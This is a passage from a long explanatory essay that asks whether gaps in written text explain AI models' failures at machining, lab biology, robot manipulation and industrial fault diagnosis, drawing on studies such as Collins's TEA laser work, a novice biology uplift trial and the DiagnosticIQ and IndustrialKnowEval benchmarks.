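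Advice didn't help in the Amodo test either. Andy asked the models to review their plans before submitting them, and scores did not improve, even when the request included 20 lines of hints about common mistakes. The models saw the hints only after writing a plan, and the hints might have worked better at the start, but the result suggests that a lack of written advice was not the main problem.

More elaborate systems look up machining knowledge before the model answers. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (Hoang, Gorsich and Castanier, 2025) describes one that organizes facts into a network and retrieves the relevant ones to help the model get exact numbers right. Retrieval can supply a cutting speed that the model can't recall, but not a trick that nobody has recorded.

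Some of the missing knowledge may exist in private files. Andy suspects that machine shops' old hard drives hold a great many drawings and the programs machinists used to make the parts. These programs would contain the single deep pass as an instruction, without any explanation, and a model trained on enough of them might learn when to use it.

Poor vision is a better explanation for most of the 2025 results, since every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to describe the part. Vision was still a weakness in mid-2026. In *Announcing PCBEval*, Greg (2026) showed four models a picture of an electronic component on a circuit board and asked whether its pins lined up with the metal pads. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Fable 5 all answered yes. Only Claude Opus 5 noticed that the component didn't match the layout of the pads. This is only one picture, however. Poor vision also can't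 explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors in planning how to machine the part, which it had described mostly correctly.

Many of those errors seem to come from weak spatial reasoning. Somebody who has never been in a machine shop could see from a sketch that the clamping block covers the spot for the hole, so a model could make that mistake without lacking craft knowledge. The MillBill paper supports this explanation. Its models had exact geometry and did not depend on vision, but they still went wrong, mainly in converting positions when a part had to be cut from the side and in allowing for the size of the tool.

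In the same paper, when Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, wrote its own programs, only 7.9% of the surface was within tolerance, less than the 10.6% for uncut stock. When it chose only the operations, tools and cutting parameters and left the geometry to other software, 97.4% was within tolerance. However, the same software reached 97.0% without a language model by following standard shop practice. *MillBill* is therefore good evidence that Qwen could not do the geometry, but it is little help in judging how much Qwen knows about machining.

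The last explanation is that models have had no practice at machining. Developers improved models' coding partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding programs that passed automatic tests. Machining has no comparably cheap and quick test. Karvonen caused thousands of dollars of damage while learning the trade, and some defects appear only years after a part goes into use.

Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* provides some indirect support. The researchers gave hard block-building tasks to AI agents running on some of the strongest models available in March 2026. The agents put some blocks in place but usually did not learn the skills they needed. The researchers suspect the main obstacle is exploration, meaning how well the agents try out actions and ideas. They did not test whether more practice would make a model better at machining.

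Practicing in simulation would be cheaper, but a model would learn only about the effects the simulator includes. A model trained in the MillBill simulator could learn to avoid cutting too deep, but it couldn't learn that a thin rod bends, because the simulator leaves out bending.

Each explanation accounts for some of the errors. Poor vision was enough to ruin most plans in 2025, and weak spatial reasoning best explains the impossible setups that continued into 2026. Missing text is the most convincing explanation for the single deep pass, but that error is a small part of the failure.

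### Building a laser from written instructions

Older evidence that written instructions can leave out something essential comes from people who had a laboratory to work in. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how British scientists learned to build a new gas laser.

Gas lasers of this kind pass electricity through a gas. At high pressure, the electricity tends to form a single spark instead of spreading evenly. The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser avoids this by sending very short pulses through the gas at right angles to the beam. A Canadian defense laboratory first operated one in 1968 and announced it in early 1970. Someone who had built one before could build the simplest version in a few days.

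In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to, and interviewed their members. He could easily tell who had succeeded, because a laser either works or it doesn't. Nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, although several had tried and some of the sources were unpublished reports. The laboratories learned through visits, phone calls and exchanges of staff.

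They also had to learn from somebody who had built a working laser. Two of the scientists described failed attempts to learn from people who had all the details but had never built one.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave an example of a missing detail. The wire from a laser's large capacitor, which stores the electric charge, to its top electrode had to be short. A long wire has too much inductance, meaning it resists sudden changes in current, and the laser won't work. A circuit diagram shows that the two parts are connected but not how far apart they are. Builders who had only the diagram put the capacitor on the bench because it was heavy, which made the wire too long. Those who had visited a working laboratory built a frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode.

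Written information could also make the job seem harder than it was. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. Another laboratory found this impossibly difficult. But a third laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory had built one with pieces of aluminum banister rail.

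Some of this knowledge could have been written down. The laboratories competed with one another, and some scientists answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article always contains enough to prove that its authors succeeded, but never enough for others to do the same. In the 2021 interview, Collins said the journals had contained very good information about how to build the laser. He was much harsher about the early articles in his 1974 paper, which is probably the better guide because he wrote it closer to the events. Since the articles' authors left things out on purpose, the study is weaker evidence about the limits of writing in general.

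Collins also acknowledged that the case was unusually favorable to his argument. The laser was so new that few scientists had learned the relevant skills in training, and even its inventors did not know which details mattered. Machining is much older, and much more has been published about it. Machinists already know that thin rods bend, so a model has a much better chance of finding the important facts in text than the British laboratories did in 1971.

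The study does apply to models in one respect. The scientists could build something, see it fail and call another laboratory, and they still could not work out what the articles had left out. A model that has only the articles is worse off. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) makes a similar argument about judgment. It describes how physicists decided to ignore a fringe paper on gravitational waves. They relied largely on tacit knowledge from conversations within a closed group of experts, which language models don't have access to.

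But the missing details of the TEA laser could be written down. Once Collins explained the problem with the wire in an interview, anyone could read about it, and a model could learn it from the text. Before then, a model trained on the published equations might have told builders to machine the electrodes very precisely, though a piece of banister rail would have worked.

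## Manual skill in a biology laboratory and in robots

A laser builder who hears that the wire has to be short can use the fact at once, but much laboratory skill takes longer to pass on, because a beginner who knows what to do still has to learn to do it. Biologists use a pipette, a hand-held tool, to draw up and release tiny volumes of liquid, and an unsteady thumb changes the volume. They also grow living cells, which they have to keep free of microbes and check by eye for signs of health. Collins would count most of this as somatic tacit knowledge.

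A language model can't practise laboratory work itself, but it can advise a beginner who does. The largest trial on the subject came closer to showing that a model helps beginners more with bench work than with planning. If manual skill is missing from text, a model should instead help much more with planning.

### Eight weeks without a teacher

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that a research non-profit ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, including YouTube. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.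 Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before the assignment and could then attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

Models had begun to outscore experts on written biology tests, and governments and AI companies worried that the models might help untrained people make dangerous viruses. The organizers therefore chose five tasks that together resemble producing a virus but use low-risk materials. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, pick the right supplies from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and work alone, though they could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

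The participants' first task was pipetting. So few were accurate enough at the start that on the second day the organizers set a looser standard for moving on to other tasks. By the end, 82% of the AI group and 78% of the internet group had met the original standard, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial. This agrees with an estimate by Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, that people learn such techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. They think learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years.

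The main measure was whether a participant completed a sequence of three further tasks, including keeping cells alive. In the AI group, 4 of 77 participants (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to AI about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). That comparison is a little less trustworthy than the one covering all participants, since people may have stopped coming because the work was going badly.

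Final success rates don't count partial progress, so Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17, apparently because the tasks were divided differently.) A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped, but the range includes a small reduction in success.

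### Few people finished

Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial that far more people would succeed than did. The table compares those assumptions with the results for the three tasks in the main sequence.

| Task | Assumed, AI group | Assumed, internet group | Found, AI group | Found, internet group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping cells alive | 58% | 53% | 69% | 55% |
| Choosing materials at a computer, then combining them | 85.5% | 58.5% | 16% | 18% |
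| Final production task | 63% | 42% | 18% | 12% |
| All three | 40.4% | 18.8% | 5% | 7% |

Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. In a companion survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, experts and people with a record of accurate forecasts predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish the sequence.

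Only nine participants finished, so one or two lucky ones could have reversed the order of the groups. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with so few finishers had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, equivalent to AI raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The main result is good evidence against the very large benefit many people expected, but poor evidence about anything smaller.

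The planners assumed that AI would add 5 percentage points on the cell task, which depends heavily on hands and eyes, and 27 points on the task that started at a computer. The table shows that AI users instead did 14 points better than the internet group on the cell task and slightly worse on the other. These differences are uncertain too, but a shortage of text about manual skill in the models' training data does not explain why they helped so little with a choice people make on a screen.

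### Wrong advice and unpractised hands

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined that second task with colleagues from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis counted 56 of the requests as correct, but only 12 people completed the task. On those figures, about four in five participants with the right materials failed at the bench, which looks like a clear case of missing manual skill.

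But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' notebooks to see what each person had used in the last attempt. Of the 60 participants, 27 had used the wrong materials, and another four had used the right materials but the wrong method. Counting only the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, raises the success rate at the bench from 21% to 41%.

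The 41% may be too high, because people who got the planning right may also have been more careful with their hands. The figures cover only the AI group, so they don't show whether the internet group went wrong at the same point. Still, participants' transcripts contain a lot of incorrect advice from the models, which Hong and colleagues had also noticed. The correct choice followed from information that participants already had on their screens. A model that got it wrong had failed to analyze the available information, much as the models in the machining tests misjudged shapes they could describe.

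The problem was partly how participants used the models. Biology benchmarks use precise questions written by experts, whereas a beginner may not know which details matter or when an answer is suspicious. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled poorly worded requests much worse than newer ones do. In the AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a dish seems an obvious way to ask whether the cells look healthy.

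More use of the models may not have helped. Neither the amount of text people exchanged with the models nor the number of pictures they uploaded predicted success with the cells. Struggling participants may have asked for more help, though, which would hide a real benefit.

### Why people preferred YouTube

Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, even though the AI group used models more often than any one website. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped.

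Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey sterile handling and the look of healthy cells better than text does. Polanyi's account of skill would predict this, because a viewer can copy the angle of the demonstrator's hand even if the demonstrator has never described or noticed it.

The ratings are weaker evidence than they appear, because they record what people felt had helped and compare one video site with several models that each did part of the same job. More importantly, both groups had YouTube, so the trial could not measure how much anyone learned from it. Measuring that would require a third group with text but no video.

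The trial compared people who had the internet with people who had both the internet and AI, so it didn't measure how much a person could learn from a model alone. A small difference between the groups means that the models added little to a web already full of instructions and videos.

In the internet group, 55% learned to keep cells alive for weeks without a mentor, although Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship and not from reading. Hong and colleagues call this rate much higher than anticipated, which is odd because they had assumed 53%. A skill that is hard to put into words can still be learned by someone with videos, plenty of supplies and permission to fail.

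### Evidence since the trial

The models in the trial are now old. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, when participants had about two weeks left. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models and took part in the trial, notes that developers released four new frontier models during the trial. METR wants such trials about twice a year. This one cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of developing some written biology benchmarks. METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

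Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found in the transcripts. They expect a new trial to show a larger benefit, but as of November 2026 they still described such a trial as future work.

Some smaller studies do point that way. The UK's AI Security Institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology task with a model as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute also says novices with a model have succeeded at hard bench tasks, and models gave more useful help with failed experiments than scientists with doctorates did. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier hands-on studies, including the institute's, as rare and either very small or short. The virology result is also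 about writing a plan, where one would expect a language model to do best.

Tests done entirely on a computer show how much difference this makes. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave 57 biology novices written questions and programming tasks. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those without. Working scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

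Part of the reason may be a reporting bias in pictures. Scientists publish their clearest images, while everyday laboratory work also produces failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting results. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks with raw data, because existing tests are built around published images and may miss this ambiguity. A model that has learned mainly from published figures may recognize success better than the many ordinary kinds of failure. Unlike the feel of a pipette, these failures are easy to record, and laboratories produce pictures of them every day but have little reason to publish them.

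### Instructions without a body

A human novice can follow incomplete instructions because anyone who reads "pick up the dish" already knows how to pick things up. A robot doesn't know how, so it needs the details that people leave out.

*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for robots, explains the problem through the paradox in its title. Things that people find hard, such as chess, have turned out to be easier for machines than things people do without thinking, such as picking up a chess piece. The company compares programming a robot to explaining the violin to a pupil, except that the robot starts with less than the pupil does. Telling a robot to start making a sandwich by picking up the knife is no use if it has not learned how to grip one.

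The company attributes this gap in web text to reporting bias and tacit knowledge. People don't post instructions for moving an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, and they couldn't put the movement into words if they tried.

An experiment in the same post gives more direct evidence than the laboratory trial. Benjie Holson had proposed household challenges for robots, such as going through a self-closing door, using a key and turning a sock inside out. Physical Intelligence took a model already trained on a wide range of robot movements and trained it further on each challenge, using under nine hours of data for most. On average, the robots completed the tasks 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through.

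The company then tried the same thing with an ordinary vision-language model, trained on pictures and text but not on robot data. It completed no tasks and got 9% of the way on average. Both models had general knowledge of what a sock or a key is, so that knowledge was evidently not enough, even with further training on the task itself. These are the company's own figures from December 2025, and it could have spent more effort on making the robots reliable. The robot also failed to turn a dress shirt the right way out, but that was because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, not because it lacked knowledge.

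### From a demonstration to training data

In the usual method, a person steers the robot's arms by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the position of each joint and the commands that move the motors, many times a second. Each moment of the recording becomes a training example:

next movement = f(camera images, joint positions, instruction in words)

Training adjusts the model *f* until its predicted movement is close to the one the demonstrator made. This works like next-word prediction, with recorded movements in place of text. The demonstrators don't have to know or describe how they do it. If they loosen their grip slightly when the sock begins to tear, the recording contains that correction.

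However, a recording contains only what the equipment picks up. Spreading peanut butter depends on pressing with the right force, which a camera doesn't measure. Also, if a robot that learns by copying drifts a centimeter off course, it may end up in a position that no demonstrator was ever in, and its next movement is then more likely to be wrong as well. Developers can reduce these errors by recording people as they recover from mistakes, or by letting the robot practise and rewarding it for success.

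The bigger difficulty is that there is little data for training robots. People had been putting text online for decades before anyone trained a language model on it, but nobody had been recording how robots' joints moved. Each hour of demonstration data takes an operator an hour to record on a robot.

### Turning human video into robot experience

Video of people is much more plentiful. First-person video, from a camera on a worker's head or chest, is especially useful because it shows the hands and objects from roughly where a robot's cameras would be. But it includes no motor commands, and it shows five-fingered hands, while many robots have a two-part gripper. The trial participants could watch a video and try the movement with hands like those on the screen, but somebody has to convert the movement into motor commands before a robot can try it.

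Lorica (2026), in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, describes a system that turned about 1,900 hours of first-person footage into more than 18,000 hours of robot training data. Software converts the person's movements into ones the robot's body could make, then draws robot arms into the video so that the pictures resemble what the robot will see when it does the task. After the software filters the results, the developers mix them with real robot demonstrations. One recording presumably yields several versions, so it would be a mistake to treat the total as 18,000 hours of different experience.

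Another system learns from human and robot video together, then from recorded robot movements, and finally adapts to the particular robot that will do the work. The largest effort Lorica mentions used more than a million hours of human video. Its developers raised their processing speed from 14,000 to 440,000 hours of recordings a week, which cut the time needed to process a million hours from well over a year to less than three weeks.

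Lorica concludes that human video is useful raw material but is not robot experience, since each of these systems still depends on data from real robots. The amounts of data also don't measure how well the robots work. A million hours of video may contain very little about a rare skill, just as a huge web corpus may contain very little Lombard. A camera on a worker's head records force and touch no better than any other camera.

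### Laboratories that need fewer hands

Some laboratories reduce their need for manual skill by giving more of the work to software-controlled instruments. In *LabApprentice* (2026), a paper on laboratory robots, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for a robot and several instruments. The researchers designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged whether each result met the criteria.

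At AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, AI agents turn a request in plain language into a plan for an experiment and coordinate the machines that carry it out. In one demonstration, the laboratory stored a digital message in DNA and then read it back. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) reports that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, refilled supplies, fixed some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved no living cells. AutoDNA's users need less manual skill than the novices in Cambridge did, partly because its builders and staff supply that skill.

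## Diagnosing faults in industrial equipment

Much of what companies know about their machines is already in writing, unlike skill with a pipette, which is hard to put into words. Companies keep records of how equipment and methods perform in real use, called field data. These include maintenance logs, years of sensor readings, reports of failed trials, and internal rules about what to check when an alarm goes off.

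Owners have good reasons to keep such records private. A maintenance log shows how often a plant stops and which machines are wearing out, information that would interest competitors, customers and insurers. Before publishing it, somebody would have to remove names and explain abbreviations, and the owner would gain little. Drug companies also have intellectual property to protect. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that their chemical structures and test results are sensitive and must stay under the company's control at all times.

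The only direct comparison found nearly the opposite of what we would expect if models lacked knowledge because internal records are private. In that case, models would do badly on questions based on those records, and people who work with the equipment would do better.

### From alarm rules to questions

In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) turned 118 maintenance rules into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. The rules came from a program to run buildings more efficiently, which began in 2011 with 18 rules and added the rest over seven years of use. Ten specialists wrote and revised them, partly by checking how much each rule saved. The rules cover 16 types of equipment, but 58% of the questions are about air-handling units, which heat, cool and circulate air in large buildings.

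Each rule consists of a set of sensor conditions, the time they have to last, and a list of likely causes or things to check. Some rules can be triggered in several ways, so software splits them into separate situations:

(A or B) and C = (A and C) or (B and C)

A rule of this form gives one set of questions about A and C, and another about B and C. In about three quarters of the questions, the model has to choose the most likely cause or action, usually from four options. The right option comes from the rule's list, and the wrong ones from rules about quite different conditions. In the remaining questions, the model has to choose the option that does not belong.

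One question describes a chiller, a machine that makes cold water for cooling a building. The chiller is switched off but has used more than 5 kW for three hours. The possible explanations are excessive cooling, an oil heater, clogged filters, and excess equipment running. The official answer is the oil heater, which keeps the lubricating oil warm so the machine can start safely.

Somebody who had never seen a chiller could rule out two of the four options, because a stopped chiller isn't cooling anything and clogged filters don't use power. The other two are harder to tell apart. An expert who reviewed Mistral Large's answer gave its explanation 10 out of 10, but also said that "excess equipment" could be right, because an auxiliary component was on.

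### Models and practitioners

De Silva and colleagues tested 29 models, first with four options per question and then with ten. The table shows average accuracy across equipment types. The last row is for a simple program that picks the option closest in meaning to the question.

| Model | Original questions | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 59.2% |
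| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72.7% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 69.9% | 55.6% |
| o1 | 65.4% | 24.8% |
| Similarity program | 52.7% | 38.9% |

The order of the top three means little. Each rule produced dozens of similar questions, so the test is only about as informative as 130 independent questions. The drop with ten options is also hard to interpret, because many of the added options came from rules about similar conditions and some may be reasonable answers.

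Nine engineering practitioners answered 40 of the original questions without looking anything up. They averaged 45.0%, and the best scored 67.5%. Experience with the equipment did not help. The four who reported working with air-handling units or chillers scored 43.8% across 80 answers about air-handling units and 41.7% across only 12 answers about chillers. On the same 40 questions, the models averaged 56.0%, and seven of them beat the best practitioner.

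Every practitioner got the same 12 questions wrong, although the people who wrote the rules considered all 12 entry-level. The top frontier model got 10 of them right. If nine people guess at random among four options, they will all be wrong about 7.5% of the time (0.75⁹), or on about three questions out of 40. Twelve is too many to explain by chance, so the practitioners must have favored the same wrong answers. Any two of them gave the same answer 55.4% of the time on average, more often than they agreed with the official answer.

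The practitioners may have shared some misconceptions. But the official answers may also reflect how one group of engineers listed causes, and a practitioner's choice could be just as sensible in another building. Certified specialists could help settle this, but none took the test. De Silva and colleagues claim only that the models beat this panel of practitioners, not specialists like those who wrote the rules.

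The models' success is less surprising given that the rules draw on guidelines from ASHRAE, a professional society for heating and cooling engineers. People have also published a great deal about common faults in building equipment. A company can keep a rule private even though most of the knowledge in it is public.

The questions also concern types of equipment, not individual machines, so the test does not measure what a technician knows about a particular machine, such as that one pump has had a sticking valve since the spring. Private logs contain this kind of knowledge, but public text almost certainly does not.

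### The vocabulary of faults

De Silva and colleagues think models have learned the vocabulary of faults more reliably than the reasoning needed to diagnose them. Of the 12 questions that every practitioner got wrong, five were easy for models, with 21 to 26 of the 29 answering each correctly. The right answers to these used technical terms related to the conditions, such as "Pump problems (VFD problems)" for a question about coolant pressure. (A VFD, or variable-frequency drive, controls a motor's speed.) Another four questions were hard, with 5 to 12 models answering each correctly. The right answers to these were vague, such as "Larger AHU problem" (an AHU is an air-handling unit).

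Mistral Large answered a multiple-choice question about a pump whose pressure had been more than 4 psi off target for two hours, while the motor's drive had stayed at its average output for the day. The model took the steady output as a sign of normal operation and blamed the pressure sensors. An expert rated this explanation 2 out of 10. The drive should have been changing the pump's speed to correct the pressure, so the steady output was itself the symptom. The expert suspected that the controls had failed or been left in manual mode. None of the four options mentioned either cause, so a model could not have shown that it knew of them.

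De Silva and colleagues also reversed the comparisons in the conditions, so that "more than" became "less than", and added the option "None of the above". They considered this the only valid answer because the conditions no longer indicated the fault. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it 20.7% of the time and the original answer 63.4% of the time. None of the eight models tested chose "None of the above" more than 24.0% of the time.

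This suggests that the models give too little weight to the values of the readings, but it may exaggerate the problem. If the chiller question were reversed, the idle chiller would use less than 5 kW, which an oil heater could also explain. Asking for a cause also implies that there is one, even when the question is reversed.

Another check shows that the best models do more than match words. De Silva and colleagues used a placeholder to replace every word that appeared in both the conditions and exactly one of the options. The four leading models lost only 2.1 percentage points on average. They must have learned which kinds of readings go with which kinds of faults, as experienced technicians do. The models are weaker at working through a particular set of readings. Each additional calculation or comparison in a question reduced Claude Opus 4.6's odds of answering correctly by about 47%.

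Progress has been slower than in other subjects. Between o1 and the best models of early 2026, the top score rose by 19.4 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but by only 8.2 points on fault diagnosis. A shortage of training text about maintenance could explain this, but so could errors in the answer key, because better models would get no credit for correct answers that contradict it.

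### Where scores fall on public industrial knowledge

*IndustrialKnowEval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, measures knowledge of industrial facts separately from reasoning with them. Its 43,282 questions cover seven industries, including electric power, metallurgy and aerospace. A language model wrote the questions from research papers, standards and textbooks, and experts helped review them. All of the sources are public, so a wrong answer can't be due to the source being private.

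The questions cover four levels. The table shows accuracy, except at the fourth level, where it shows the average grade. For the last column, Wang and colleagues put a smaller set of questions into the same single-answer format and tested 12 models on them.

| Level | What the model has to do | Average of 18 models | GPT-6 Sol | Average in the same format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Recall a term, value or category | 70.4% | 89.7% | 74.0% |
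| Comprehension | Explain a principle or process | 77.9% | 92.9% | 80.5% |
| Reasoning | Find every correct cause or comparison | 50.7% | 72.6% | 69.5% |
| Engineering application | Write a diagnosis or recommendation | 68.6% | 76.2% | – |

Scores fall most sharply at the reasoning level, but much of the drop comes from the scoring. A model got credit only if it selected every correct option and no others. In the single-answer format, the gap between comprehension and reasoning shrank from 27 points to 11, though all 12 models still did worse on reasoning.

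Most of the models answered with their reasoning mode off or at its lowest setting. This doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because when Wang and colleagues asked 11 of the models (not including GPT-6 Sol) to think step by step, scores at this level rose by only 2.8 points on average.

On the written questions, models scored higher on engineering application than on reasoning, which seems to contradict this result. But a language model graded the answers, and two other models gave noticeably lower grades on average. As in the Igbo tests, recognizing a good explanation was much easier than producing one. When Wang and colleagues turned a sample of these questions into multiple choice, GPT-5 got 98.9% of them right.

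Exact numbers were the models' most consistent weakness in factual recall. GPT-6 Sol got 26% of the questions about specific values wrong, compared with 4% to 7% for other types of memory question. Many of these values probably appear in only a few documents. Reviewers tried to remove questions that nobody could answer without the original document, but some remained. For example, 14 of the 18 models got a question wrong about which threats to mine safety a particular analysis identified.

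The models also made many of the same mistakes. On 6.8% of the questions at the first three levels, at least 12 of the 18 models chose the same wrong answer. Some of these may be errors in the answer key. Most of the documents behind the questions are available to any developer, so models can share errors even when the source material isn't secret.

### Training on private records

The maintenance rules also provide a small test of what a language model gains from internal records. De Silva and colleagues trained three small models on the questions about air-handling units, then tested them on other equipment. With the better of two training methods, scores rose from 44.5% to 61.8% for Llama 3.1, from 56.6% to 63.8% for Granite 3.3, and from 66.9% to 80.3% for Qwen3.

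These are large gains, but the models may not have learned much about machines. On air-handling units, the equipment covered in training, the same methods raised Llama's score by only 2 points and lowered Granite's by 4. If the models had learned facts from the rules, they should have improved most on this equipment. They may instead have learned how the questions work and what kind of answer the rule writers preferred. A single example can't contain much knowledge of equipment, yet in a separate test on about a dozen new rules, showing Mistral Large one example raised its score from 42% to 58%.

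The largest measured case of training on private records is MELLODDY, a drug research project that ran from 2019 to 2022. Ten drug companies trained models together without showing one another their data. They used federated learning, in which each company trains a copy of a model on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model's internal numbers. Combining these changes produces a model that has learned from every company's records.

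These models use a molecule's structure to predict how it will behave in a laboratory test. They are not language models and can't answer questions in words. *MELLODDY* (2022), the project's own paper, reports that the data included more than 2.6 billion confidential results on over 21 million molecules, and that all ten companies' models improved.

The improvements were small. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, gives them as a share of the distance to a perfect score:

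improvement = (joint score − solo score) / (perfect score − solo score)

The companies' own models scored between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1 at predicting whether a molecule is active. Joint training closed 4% of the gap to a perfect score, which would raise a model from 0.70 to about 0.71. For predicting measured quantities, it closed 2% of the gap. Joint training also widened the range of molecules for which the models could make confident predictions, by a median of 12%.

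However, each company already had a large private collection, so the project measured the value of adding other companies' records to that collection. It did not measure what private data would add to a model trained only on public data, which is closer to the situation of a language model that has never processed a maintenance log. The gain in range makes sense because each company's data covers only what that company has worked on. *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology* makes this point and adds that private data is usually cleaner than public data.

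Joint training can also be unfair. In *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026), former AstraZeneca scientist Andrew Buchanan said that companies that contributed a lot of data to MELLODDY got little out of it, and less than companies that contributed only a little. Later projects choose their partners more carefully. Eli Lilly's TuneLab lets other companies use its models in return for training on their data. By April 2026, it had accepted only about 50 of more than 600 applicants.

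The partners also have to agree on how to record their data. This would probably be harder for maintenance logs than for drug tests, because technicians at different plants use their own abbreviations and may describe the same fault differently.

### Results that nobody publishes

Even combined, the drug companies' records cover only some of the molecules that matter. Ola Engkvist, an AstraZeneca chemist who worked on MELLODDY, told Amsen that the bottleneck is the data's limited diversity. Models also need to learn from negative results, such as tests in which a molecule had no effect. A model trained only on molecules that worked has little evidence about which similar ones will fail.

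Companies could share their failed compounds without giving away a successful drug, but *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, another 2026 review, says they are often unwilling to because they regard their collections as valuable assets. A failed compound may still show competitors what a company is working on.

The number of unpublished negative results is probably enormous, but it is hard to determine because the companies hold the records. When a company tests a large collection of molecules against one target, most of them usually do nothing, so a large share of MELLODDY's 2.6 billion results are likely to be negative. Safety testing has a smaller but more definite figure, with companies sharing information from more than 10,000 drug safety studies in a project called eTRANSAFE, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*.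 Neither figure counts only failures, and some of the results may have been published.

Engkvist suggests that companies might do better to produce new data together and make it public. AstraZeneca has joined Ligand-AI, a project that is testing how proteins interact with billions of small molecules and will publish the results for anyone to train on.

Some negative results in maintenance are recorded only in logs. For example, a technician replaces a sensor and the alarm comes back the next day, which shows that the sensor was not the problem. The rules behind DiagnosticIQ list possible causes of an alarm but not how often each one is responsible, although many of the questions ask for the most likely cause. A model could learn the possible causes from a manual, but it would need the logs to learn how common each one is.

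## Wikipedia facts that models store but cannot recall

GPT-6 Sol may have gotten specific industrial values wrong either because it never learned them or because it couldn't recall them. An accuracy score would be the same in both cases.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), from Google Research and the Technion in Israel, built a test called WikiProfile to separate Wikipedia facts that a model never stored from those it stored but can't recall. Their paper, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, calls the first kind empty shelves and the second lost keys. The strongest models had few empty shelves and many lost keys.

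### Why rare facts looked missing

Earlier research had suggested that models get rare facts wrong because they never stored them. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many documents in a model's training text mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about 10 documents matched, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

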